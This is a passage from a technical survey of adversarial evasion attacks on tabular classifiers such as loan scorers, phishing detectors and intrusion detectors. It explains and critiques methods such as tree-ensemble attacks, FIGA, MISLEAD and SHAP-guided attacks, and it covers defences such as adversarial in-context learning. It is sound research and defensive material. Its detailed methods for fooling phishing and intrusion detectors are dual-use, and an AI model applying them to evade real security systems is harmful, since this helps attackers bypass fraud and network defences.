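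The 89.2% success rate is high, but it comes from one model with only four features, two of them categorical features that A2PM had an 80% chance of changing. The rate may be much lower for a model that uses hundreds of features.

Two other attacks work only on categorical features, where trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten features with five values each allow almost ten million rows. OMPGS, from Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), builds up a set of features to change. At each step, it uses the gradient to add the most promising feature, then looks for the combination of values for the features in the set that damages the prediction most.

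FEAT, from Bao, Han and colleagues (2023), treats each feature as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It tries the feature with the highest sum of average gain so far and a bonus that is larger for features with fewer tries. For example, changing employment type may have raised the score by 0.05 on average over ten tries, and changing job title by 0.03 on its only try. FEAT may still pick job title next, because one try is too few to estimate its average gain well. Neither attack handles relations between features, and according to Simonetto and colleagues, both were tested only on datasets made up entirely of categorical features.

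### Learned generators

A search starts again for every row, whereas a trained generator alters each new row in a single pass. IDSGAN, which Lin, Shi and Xue introduced in 2018 to test intrusion detectors, trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a malicious record and random noise and outputs an altered record. The second network, the discriminator, learns to imitate the target detector from the labels that the detector gives to normal and altered records, so it is in effect a surrogate that the attacker keeps updating. The generator uses the discriminator's gradient to learn to make its records look harmless.

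The attacker needs many queries during training but none to produce an altered row afterwards. IDSGAN also leaves unchanged the features that make each kind of attack work, such as the basic connection data and traffic counts for an attack that floods a server. Later attacks adapt general-purpose table generators such as CTGAN by adding a term to their training objective that rewards fooling the target.

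Generators often break constraints because they are usually trained only to produce rows that look typical and fool the model, and such rows can still be inconsistent. For a loan of 10,800 over 24 months, a generator might produce an instalment of 452.70, which looks plausible but should be 450. IDSGAN keeps functional features unchanged, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the features it does change may also depend on one another.

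In a comparison by Dyrmishi and colleagues, most generator-based attacks performed worse than gradient or search attacks. One likely reason is that a generator must learn a single way of altering rows that works for every applicant, while MOEVA can try 10,000 versions of one applicant's row. Generators therefore best suit an attacker who has many rows to alter and can query the target freely beforehand, and they are a poor choice for testing a model's robustness.

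## Attacks on tree ensembles and tabular foundation models

Many organisations classify tabular data with tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, rather than neural networks. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, which can make them look more robust than they are. Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative, have gradients but classify each new row by comparing it with labelled examples.

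### Why a small change reveals nothing about a tree

Suppose the bank scores loans with a single decision tree that has two splits (all numbers are invented):

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Instalment below 460 | 0.55 |
| Instalment of 460 or more, income below 35,000 | 0.40 |
| Instalment of 460 or more, income of 35,000 or more | 0.60 |

The loan row has an instalment of 500 and an income of 31,000, so its score is 0.40. Lowering the instalment to 499 or even 461 leaves the score unchanged, but at 459 it jumps to 0.55 and the bank approves the loan. The score's gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined.

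ZOO, the attack that estimates gradients from queries, makes a tiny test change to one feature and calculates

(score after the change − score before) / size of the change

When the attacker changes the instalment by 1 as a test, the result is (0.40 − 0.40) / 1 = 0. The attacker learns neither that a lower instalment would help nor how much lower it would have to be. This is why ZOO failed completely against CatBoost in Silva and colleagues' tests.

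An ensemble adds up or averages the scores of many trees. It has more thresholds and smaller jumps than a single tree, but the score is still flat between thresholds. If the ensemble compares the instalment with 50 thresholds, the possible instalments fall into 51 intervals, and all values in an interval give the same score. An attacker who knows the trees then has only 51 options to consider for that feature.

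### The exact attack and its cost

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) use these intervals to find the smallest change that flips an ensemble's decision. They write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a standard solver.

For the two-split tree, let p₁ be 1 if the instalment is below 460 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ be 1 if the income is below 35,000 and 0 otherwise. The variables l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for the three leaves, in the order of the table. The constraints are:

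l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1

p₁ = l₁

l₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₃

0.55 l₁ + 0.40 l₂ + 0.60 l₃ ≥ 0.5

The first line puts the row in exactly one leaf, the next two make that leaf agree with the splits, and the last requires an approval. The original row has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so the number of changed features is p₁ + (1 − p₂). Two solutions change only one feature, setting either the instalment just below 460 or the income to 35,000. If the attacker minimises distance instead, the solver compares the shortest move into each new interval. Dividing instalments by a range of 2,000 and incomes by a range of 100,000 gives distances of 0.02 and 0.04, so the solver lowers the instalment.

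With more trees, the program adds leaf variables for each tree and sums the trees' scores. It also keeps thresholds on the same feature consistent, so that an instalment below 440 also counts as below 460.

The attacker can add other linear rules, such as requiring exactly one employment category to apply. If the term is fixed at 24 months, "amount = 24 × instalment" is also linear. If the term can change too, the rule multiplies two unknowns and no longer fits a linear program, but the attacker could solve a separate program for each possible term.

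Unlike the attacks covered so far, this one can prove that a row is safe. If the solver finds that the program has no solution, the model will not misclassify any altered version of that row. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses this method as the strongest white-box attack for that reason. The paper also notes that the attack can minimise any linear cost, so the objective could be an amount of money instead of a distance.

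The drawback is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding a row with the wanted decision at any distance from the original is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble in which each tree checks one clause of the puzzle. The tree outputs 1 if the clause is true, or minus the total number of clauses if it is false. The sum is positive only if every clause is true, so finding a row with a positive score solves the puzzle.

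Ordinary ensembles were much easier to attack than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked 100 images of handwritten twos and sixes, with 784 pixels each. The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate of the seven models, but the smallest changes were enough to fool them under all four distance measures tested. The study used only approximate attacks on the neural network and one other model, which may make those two look more robust than they are. But it used exact attacks on the linear models, and fooling them still took larger changes than fooling the trees. These results come from images, in which every pixel can change independently.

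The same paper has a faster attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature raises the score most. Kantchelian and colleagues used it to generate more than 11 million altered images, then trained a hardened ensemble on them. The exact solver was still searching for an attack on this ensemble after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best solution it had found after an hour. An attacker had to change more pixels than before, but smaller changes were enough under the other three distances, so the long solving time was not a sign of general robustness.

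*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) searches over combinations of leaves instead of solving the full program. A row lands in one leaf of each tree, and the attack moves between combinations that differ in a single tree. It starts from an altered row that already fools the ensemble and moves closer to the original until no neighbouring combination is closer. The result may not be the smallest possible change, because a closer combination could be several moves away.

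### XGBoost under ZOO and Square Attack

An attacker without access to the trees can also try larger changes than ZOO does. Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that make the prediction worse. If instalments have a standard deviation of 300 and the budget is 0.3 standard deviations, the attack can lower the instalment from 500 to as low as 410, crossing the threshold at 460 that ZOO's test change never reached.

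*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compares the two attacks and HopSkipJump on four cybersecurity datasets. It reports a robustness index, the model's accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. If an attack never affects the model, the index equals the model's clean accuracy.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
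|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
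| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable under ZOO and very weak under Square Attack. ZOO used 980 queries per row at each budget, while Square Attack used 150, so ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower XGBoost's index. The gap between the two attacks remained when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiments with five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset.

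ZOO did better against random forests. The paper attributes this to smoother decision boundaries, but a forest's score is also flat between thresholds. A likelier reason is that the forests had deeper trees (12 levels against XGBoost's 6 on the phishing data) and so probably more thresholds for a small change to cross. The paper also suggests that ZOO works better with fewer features. Its results do not fit this well, since the forest's index was lower on HIKARI-2021 (83 features) than on NF-ToN-IoT (10 features).

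The study tested only 300 rows per dataset, or 120 for HopSkipJump. It enforced no constraints, so Square Attack could change a byte count without changing the packet count that limits it. An index of 0.36 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on XGBoost's robustness to valid attacks, because constraints would make the attack less successful and more queries would make it more successful.

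On the phishing data, retraining XGBoost on rows altered by Square Attack raised its index under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered rows. The same retraining lowered the forest's index on the same data from 0.769 to 0.720.

### Attributions that shift while the prediction holds

Rajhans and Khawarey also measured what the attacks did to the models' SHAP values. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

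ESI = 1 − average of D(ε) / D(0.3) over all budgets ε up to 0.3

Here D(ε) is the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at budget ε. The ESI is 0.5 if the changes grow in proportion to the budget and close to 0 if they reach their full size at the smallest budget. Under ZOO, the ESI was between 0.06 and 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.14 and 0.29 for the random forest.

The SHAP values of a tree ensemble depend only on which side of each threshold the row falls. ZOO must therefore have moved rows across some of XGBoost's thresholds, even though it rarely changed the model's decision. An analyst who uses SHAP values to investigate a phishing alert could focus on the wrong feature even when the alert is correct.

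However, a low ESI does not show that the SHAP values moved far. Two models whose SHAP values move by 0.001 and by 1 can have the same ESI, because each model's shift is compared only with its own maximum. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the forest's under Square Attack, yet XGBoost had the better ESI (0.176 against 0.093). The raw shifts are also hard to compare, because they are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the forest. The study is good evidence that attributions can change while predictions stay the same, but weaker evidence that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than a forest's.

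### What a claim that trees are robust needs

A failed ZOO attack is almost no evidence that a tree ensemble is robust. A convincing claim of robustness requires either exact solutions or the failure of several attacks that make larger changes. The attacks must also satisfy the data's constraints.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, using MOEVA, the genetic search, with each dataset's constraints enforced. XGBoost's accuracy on the attacked class fell from 97.4% to 16.3% on phishing pages and from 67.9% to 10.3% on loans. Under the same attack, the random forest's accuracy was 48.3% and 27.5%, respectively. These results leave little support for a general claim that trees are robust.

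### Attacking a surrogate instead

Because a tree ensemble has no gradient, an attacker can also alter the row using the gradient of a surrogate model, such as a neural network, and then submit the altered row to the ensemble.

A neural network surrogate usually replaces a jump in a tree's score with a slope. Suppose the surrogate's score rises steadily from 0.40 at an instalment of 500 to 0.55 at 450. Its gradient shows that lowering the instalment raises the score, which the tree's gradient does not. At 465 the surrogate's score is 0.505, but the tree's is still 0.40, so the altered row fools only the surrogate. At 455 it fools both. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has good reason to change the row more than is needed to cross the surrogate's boundary.

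*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses this method against XGBoost and two foundation models. The surrogate is a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on the probabilities that the target returns. The attack takes 50 gradient steps with momentum and halves the step size every ten steps. The surrogate agreed with the target on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but any accurate model would agree about as often, because the targets were almost always correct. The figure does not measure how well the surrogate matches the target on altered rows.

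Djilani and colleagues instead used surrogates trained on the same dataset as the target, which requires no queries. Transfer sometimes worked better than attacking the trees directly. The direct attack reduced the loan forest's robust accuracy to 27.5%, but rows altered to fool VIME, a neural network, reduced it to 6.5%. The direct attack had evidently missed many valid altered rows that fool the forest. A tester should therefore include transfer attacks even with full access to the target model.

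### How a foundation model classifies a row

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN or TabICL is pretrained on a large collection of tables, often synthetic. A bank can then give it past loans with their outcomes, called the context, and a new application, which the model classifies without retraining.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it took a weighted vote among the context rows' labels. For example, if the model gives weights of 0.35 and 0.25 to two refused loans and 0.40 to an approved one, the new application's approval score is 0.40. Across 49 datasets, the scores from such a vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's actual probabilities. When the researchers forced all the weights to be equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%.

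TabICLv2 behaves more as if it averaged the internal representations for each class and chose the class with the nearest average. This rule was 85.4% accurate across the same datasets, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

An evasion attack alters only the new row, whereas changing the context rows is poisoning. In the voting example, a smaller amount and instalment might shift the weights to 0.25 and 0.20 for the refused loans and 0.55 for the approved one, which would flip the decision. The model is a neural network, so an attacker who knows its parameters and context can calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the new row's features.

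### Direct attacks on TabPFN and TabICL

Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAA, which runs the gradient attack CAPGD and then the search attack MOEVA. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its context of up to 10,000 rows. The table gives accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack, with the implied valid success rate in parentheses. CAPGD cannot run on trees, so XGBoost and the random forest faced only MOEVA.

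| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% (85%) | 97.1% → 25.2% (74%) | 70.7% → 30.8% (56%) |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% (83%) | 96.7% → 20.2% (79%) | 75.5% → 30.5% (60%) |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% (85%) | 97.4% → 16.3% (83%) | 80.4% → 35.7% (56%) |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% (57%) | 95.9% → 48.3% (50%) | 49.3% → 11.0% (78%) |
| STG network | 66.0% → 52.6% (20%) | 93.3% → 56.9% (39%) | 77.6% → 63.6% (18%) |

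The foundation models were significantly more vulnerable than STG but about as easy to attack as XGBoost. They also did better than some neural networks, including two whose robust accuracy on loans was below 1%. The paper's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones therefore does not hold for all the specialised models tested.

CAPGD alone overstated robustness here, as it did for TabNet on the botnet data. TabICL's robust accuracy on phishing pages was 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% after the MOEVA search. Raising the number of MOEVA generations from 50 to 200 strengthened the attack further, more than halving both foundation models' robust accuracy on this dataset.

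### Foundation models as surrogates

A foundation model is a convenient surrogate because the attacker only has to supply labelled rows. Djilani and colleagues took the rows built to attack each model and tested them on all the others. The robust accuracy of the two tree ensembles, in percent, is below.

| Data | Target | Direct attack | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
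| Loans | Random forest | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 |
| Loans | XGBoost | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 46.6 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 11.9 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 |

Foundation models were the best surrogates only for XGBoost on the intensive-care data. Attacks built on them usually transferred to a tree ensemble better than attacks built on the other tree ensemble, but attacks built on a well-chosen neural network generally transferred better still. The best network varied from case to case, so an attacker who could not test the networks on the target would not know which to choose.

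Keeping the context secret offers some protection. TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on loans was 9.2% when the attacker knew its exact context, 32.6% when the attacker drew a different context from the same data, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the true context. Secrecy made little difference on the intensive-care data, where the corresponding figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

### A defence that changes the context

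Djilani and colleagues propose a version of adversarial training for foundation models that leaves the weights alone and puts the attacked rows into the context. They call it adversarial in-context learning (AICL):

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Use four parts as the context and attack rows in the remaining part.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original, correct labels.
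4. Repeat for the other parts, then make new splits and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original row, so changes do not build up over the rounds. The defence probably works because an altered application now resembles context rows that attackers might have produced, and those rows are labelled "refused".

The table compares the robust accuracy, in percent, of AICL and adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights. Both defences used CAA with a budget of 0.3, while the final attack had a budget of 0.5.

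| Model | Data | No defence | Fine-tuning | AICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Loans | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | Phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | Intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | Loans | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL | Phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| TabICL | Intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

AICL lowered ordinary accuracy on the whole test set by at most 2.1 points, so the gains do not come from assigning almost every row to the attacked class. But the best adversarially trained networks remained more robust, with TabTransformer keeping 69.9% on loans.

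How well AICL protects a model depends heavily on which attack it uses during the defence. When AICL used only CAPGD, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% on phishing pages against CAPGD but 25.9% against CAA, almost the same as with no defence. This version needs less computation, but it mainly taught the model to resist the attack used in the defence.

### Comparing an attack with random noise

An attack may have a high success rate because the model fails on almost any change of the same size, rather than because the attack chose the change well. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests for this with a control that few other studies include. For each attacked row, it also tests a version in which every feature is changed by a random amount within the same budget. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the attack gains by choosing the direction of the change.

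The experiments used two network intrusion datasets, N-BaIoT and CIC-IDS2017, with 2,000 labelled rows for each model and five repetitions. On N-BaIoT, with a budget of 0.50 standard deviations, the surrogate attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, while random noise changed 26.1%. The attack's advantage over noise was therefore 38.6 percentage points. The 64.7% figure alone would overstate the effect of the optimisation, because noise also causes some of these errors.

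Against TabICL, the attack's advantage over noise depended on the dataset and the budget. On CIC-IDS2017, it fell from 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 to 0.6 points at 0.50. On N-BaIoT, it rose from 0.1 to 51.4 points over the same budgets.

If both rates are high, a small advantage means that an attacker needs no surrogate, queries or knowledge of the model. It may also mean that ordinary measurement errors would cause wrong decisions. Studies should therefore report both rates, since the difference could be small both for a model that resists both kinds of change and for one that fails under both.

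The control also makes noise look somewhat weaker than it should. The noise moves each feature by a random amount between zero and the limit, while a gradient attack tends to push many features to the limit. If the attack moved every feature to the limit, its L2 distance would be about √3, or 1.7, times that of the noise. A stricter control would move every feature to the limit in a random direction. Neither the attack nor the noise had to respect constraints, so the rates do not measure how often real network traffic could fool these models.

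## Attacks that change the most important features

Gradient attacks and searches usually select which features to change as they run. An explanation-guided attack first ranks the features by importance, then changes those near the top. Most published versions follow the same five steps, though their details differ.

| Step | What the attacker decides | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which features to change | Labelled rows for a global ranking, or the model's outputs or parameters for SHAP |
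| Direction | Whether to raise or lower each feature | The average row of each class, SHAP values or a gradient |
| Size | How far to move each feature | The range of each feature |
| Test | Whether the decision has flipped | One query for each altered row |
| Stop | Whether to try again with a different change | The answers to earlier queries, and a limit on size or attempts |

An attacker with labelled loan data from elsewhere can complete the first three steps without contacting the bank. Testing requires access to the bank's model or a surrogate. An attacker who has neither can only submit one altered application and see whether the bank approves it.

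### FIGA: imitating the average of the other class

The Feature Importance Guided Attack (FIGA), by Gressel and colleagues, needs no gradient and can use any global ranking of feature importance, such as one based on Gini impurity, information gain or permutation importance. The attacker chooses the number of features to change, n, and the attack strength, ε.

The direction comes from the class averages:

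direction = sign(mean in the wanted class − mean in the current class)

If approved loans have an average instalment of 400 and refused loans have one of 620, FIGA lowers the instalment. It then scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and moves each chosen feature by the same amount:

step = (ε / n) × S

Here S is the sum of all the scaled values in the row. FIGA keeps each result between 0 and 1, converts it back to the original units and rounds whole-number features toward their original values.

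Suppose the model reads only the amount, the instalment and the income, with ranges that start at 0 and end at 50,000, 2,000 and 100,000. The scaled values of the loan row are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.31, so S is 0.80. Approved applicants have smaller loans, lower instalments and higher incomes on average, and the ranking is instalment, income, amount. With ε = 0.15, FIGA returns these rows:

| n | Step | Amount | Instalment | Income | Instalment the contract requires |
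|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 12,000 | 260 | 31,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 12,000 | 380 | 37,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10,000 | 420 | 35,000 | 417 |

The total change is 0.12 in each case, and a larger n spreads it over more features. All three rows break the instalment rule, and FIGA has no repair step to correct them. The third row comes close to satisfying the rule only because the amount and the instalment happen to fall by similar proportions.

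The paper's text describes each feature as moving in proportion to its own value, but the published algorithm adds the same scaled amount to every feature. That amount depends on S, so the same ε changes some rows much more than others. Each one-hot encoded feature adds 1 to S, whatever its value. If employment type were also an input, S would rise from 0.80 to 1.80, and the step for n = 3 would rise from 0.04 to 0.09.

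Because FIGA rounds toward the original value, it can switch a one-hot column only if the step is at least 1, the column's whole range. It handles each column separately, so it could mark a contract as permanent while leaving it marked as fixed-term.

FIGA can also change a feature in the wrong direction because it relies on class averages. Suppose high earners borrow more and usually get their loans, so that approved loans average 18,000 and refused loans average 11,000. FIGA would then raise the loan amount, even if a larger loan lowers an applicant's score when income stays the same.

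### FIGA on rows of data

Gressel and colleagues tested FIGA on four phishing datasets and on Adult. The main phishing dataset has 138,473 phishing pages and 210,266 legitimate ones, each described by 52 features of its address and HTML code. The results cover six target models, although the paper's introduction lists five. For each model and dataset, they searched for the best combination of n, ε and ranking method. The table shows these results for the main dataset, next to the results for real pages.

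| Model | Success on rows | n | ε | Success on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 6 | 0.246 | 1.4% |
| Standard neural network | 100% | 7 | 0.57 | 12.7% |
| fastai tabular network | 100% | 49 | 0.491 | 21.1% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 25 | 4.0 | 24.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 20 | 4.0 | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 21 | 4.0 | 10.7% |

The success rate is the relative fall in recall, the share of phishing pages that the model detects. The random forest's recall fell from 97.5% to 3.7% under attack. The tests on rows did not check whether a change was plausible, so their results are not valid success rates.

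The abstract gives an average success rate of 94%, but the 30 best results across all models and datasets average 99.5%. Both figures overstate what the assumed attacker could achieve. On the main dataset, the search covered 52 values of n, 50 of ε and five ranking methods, or 13,000 combinations for each model. An attacker who can't query the target can't tell which combination works best. This matters less for logistic regression and the neural networks, which FIGA could fool with any of the five rankings.

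Some of the changes are also very large, so a 100% success rate is weak evidence that small changes would work. The tree-based models in the table needed an ε of 4.0, the largest value tested. If a page's scaled values add up to 5, the setting used against the random forest moves each of the 21 features by up to 0.95 of its range. On Adult, the best attack on logistic regression used n = 9 and ε = 1.144. Adult has eight categorical features, so if all of them were one-hot encoded, each row's scaled values added up to at least 8 and the step was at least 1.02 times a feature's range. FIGA would then have pushed all nine features to their minimum or maximum.

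The tests are weak evidence that ranking the features helps. Gressel and colleagues conclude that the ranking method matters far less than n and ε, and only ε was clearly correlated with success. They did not test a version of the attack that chose features at random. The best attack on the fastai network changed 49 of the 52 features, so the ranking excluded only three.

The paper compares FIGA with an earlier attack by Lee and colleagues, which copies the values of the most important features from a legitimate page into a phishing page. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector finds phishing pages across all thresholds. The earlier attack reduced this area from 99.1 to 69.4, and FIGA reduced it from 96.1 to 39.3 on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues did not specify how many features they changed or by how much, so FIGA's larger effect may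 partly be due to larger changes.

### From altered rows to real pages

Gressel and colleagues then built phishing pages from the altered rows. Their paper gives the average success rate of these pages as 13.05% in the abstract and 52% in the introduction. The 52% figure cannot be correct, because the six results in the last column of the table average about 13% and the highest is 24%.

One reason for the fall is that the attack could change only eight of the 52 features. The authors added elements to the pages but removed none, because removing them might have broken a page. They also did not change the addresses, which five of the ten highest-ranked features on the main dataset describe. They had to stop changing the amount of text as well, because the pages grew to gigabytes.

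The added elements also changed other features, which sometimes made the page less like a legitimate one. New images, for example, increase the amount of text in the code. The authors therefore extracted all the features again from each finished page. This also ensures that the features agree with one another, so the 13% is much closer to a valid success rate than the results on rows. The authors opened 100 of the pages by hand, and all loaded and looked the same as before.

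The models' robustness ranking also changed. Logistic regression was one of the easiest models to fool with altered rows but by far the hardest to fool with real pages, probably because it relies on features that the attacker could not change. The decision tree needed the largest ε on rows, so a defender relying on those results would choose it over logistic regression, but it was the easiest model to fool with real pages.

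Gressel and colleagues expect removing elements and changing addresses would raise the success rate, and they suggest a version of FIGA that takes several steps instead of one. They also believe a small sample would be enough to find the directions, although their tests used the averages of the whole training set.

### MISLEAD: directions from SHAP and a search for the size

In *MISLEAD*, Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) use the target model instead of class averages to choose the direction of the attack's changes. The attacker must be able to query the model but doesn't need access to its parameters. The main example uses a bank marketing dataset with 41,188 rows and 20 features.

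The attacker calculates SHAP values for every row, then labels each feature value as low, medium or high and each SHAP value as positive, neutral or negative. For each class and feature, the attacker records the most common sign at each level. In loan data, for example, low instalments might usually have positive SHAP values for "approved", and high instalments negative ones. A conversion table then lists, for each pair of classes, which way to change each feature, such as lowering the instalment to move from "refused" to "approved".

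This can correct FIGA's error with the loan amount. If a larger amount lowers the score at a given income, high amounts will tend to have negative SHAP values for "approved", even though approved loans are larger on average. But the table records only the most common sign, so it can still be wrong for an unusual applicant.

To find the size, Khazanchi and colleagues use binary search on ε, the largest allowed change to a scaled feature. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.5. Suppose an application gets approved whenever ε is at least 0.05, and the search stops once the remaining range is narrower than 0.01:

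| ε tested | Decision | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | approved | 0 to 0.250 |
| 0.125 | approved | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.063 | approved | 0 to 0.063 |
| 0.031 | refused | 0.031 to 0.063 |
| 0.047 | refused | 0.047 to 0.063 |
| 0.055 | approved | 0.047 to 0.055 |

Six tests are enough here, but calculating SHAP values for the whole dataset beforehand takes far more queries.

The search finds the smallest ε only if every larger ε also works. Suppose the bank approves instalments between 400 and 460 but refuses lower ones because such small loans are unprofitable. If instalments range up to 2,000, an ε of 0.25 would lower the instalment from 500 to 0, and the bank would refuse the loan. The search would then try only larger values of ε and miss the successful ones between 0.02 and 0.05.

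The attack also treats categories in a doubtful way, replacing them with numbers scaled from 0 to 1. If contract type is coded as 0 for fixed-term, 0.5 for permanent and 1 for self-employed, "raising" it has no real meaning, and a change of 0.2 gives a value between two categories. The method limits the size of each change, but its description includes no step to repair relations between features.

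### A SHAP-ranked attack on models that return only labels

MISLEAD moves the features in fixed directions. By contrast, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, use random changes and binary search, much like the decision-based attacks described earlier. The target returns only a label, and SHAP values decide which features the attack tries most often. The method works as follows:

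1. **Choose a feature.** A feature's chance of being chosen is proportional to the absolute size of its SHAP value. If the instalment has a value of −0.09 and the term has +0.01, the attack chooses the instalment nine times as often.
2. **Change it.** The attack moves a number by a random amount and keeps it within its range, or replaces a category with another valid one.
3. **Expand.** It makes larger changes until the label flips.
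4. **Return to the boundary.** It uses binary search between the last row that kept its label and the first row that lost it.
5. **Refine.** It moves features back toward their original values, one at a time, as long as the label stays flipped.

The tests used five datasets and eight models, including XGBoost, TabPFN and the language model RoBERTa. The attack ran for at most ten iterations with a step size of 0.1. The targeted success rate was 100% for all eight models on three of the datasets. On the other two, forest cover and credit card approval, it was between 95.4% and 97.6%, except for RoBERTa without fine-tuning, where it was 100%.

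The average number of iterations ranged from 3.27 to 10, but this is not the number of queries. The authors estimate that refinement alone can take up to K × d queries, where d is the number of features and K is the maximum number of updates for each. With 20 features and ten updates, the limit is 200 queries. The attacker must also obtain the SHAP values, and the method section does not explain how to do so from labels alone. An attacker could treat refusal as 0 and approval as 1, but nearly every variant of an application far from the boundary would get a 0, so its SHAP values would reveal little.

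The iteration counts are also odd. On forest cover and credit card approval, the average is exactly 10 for every model except the untuned RoBERTa. Since the limit is ten, every row must have used all ten iterations for those models. But Kazoom and colleagues describe success on these datasets as rising gradually until near the limit, so some rows should have needed fewer.

The method is supposed to enforce ranges, whole numbers, valid categories and domain rules, but the main results do not include the share of altered rows that satisfy them. The results also cover models that barely worked. For example, RoBERTa without fine-tuning classified only 29.6% of Titanic passengers correctly, and reversing its predictions would have raised that to 70.4%.

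Some of the successful attacks may not expose model errors, because changing a row can also change its correct label. In the Balance-Scale dataset, the label is the way a scale tips, which depends on weight times distance on each side. One row has a weight of 1 on both sides, at a distance of 3 on the left and 4 on the right, so the scale tips right. If the attack raises the left weight to 2, the left side comes to 6 and the scale tips left. A model that changes its answer to "left" is correct, but the attack counts as a success. The same can happen in TicTacToe, where changing one square can change who won. The 100% success rates on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that the models are easy to fool.

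The paper compares its credit card results with figures from earlier studies, which range from 32% to 97%. The comparison is not direct because the attacks, models and test conditions differ. The paper also lists DeepFool at 79.8%, although Ballet and colleagues reported 100% on all four of their credit datasets.

### Attacks on network intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors classify connections as harmless or malicious using features such as packet counts and durations. In *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, Okada and colleagues (2025) change as few of these features as possible, because each extra change makes it harder to produce traffic that has the altered values and still does what the attacker wants.

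They begin with malicious connections that the detector misses and use KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only inputs and output scores, to find the features that matter most for these mistakes. They then compare missed and detected connections on three leading features to see which way to change those features in a detected connection. They also check how strongly each feature correlates with the others, because changing a more independent feature causes fewer side effects. Finally, a person chooses one feature, produces the altered traffic and confirms that the attack still works.

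Okada and colleagues tested two neural networks, each trained on a public dataset and then on traffic from the researchers' own test network. The attacks were password guessing and cross-site scripting, which injects code into a web page.

| Attack | Training data | Importance rank of the main feature changed | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | top three | 95.7% |
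| Password guessing | TON_IoT | third | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | CIC-IDS2017 | first | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | TON_IoT | fifth | 100% |

For the TON_IoT detector, the attacker could not realistically change the two highest-ranked features, so a person looked further down the ranking and decided which features were usable. An automatic attack that always changed the top feature would have produced impossible traffic.

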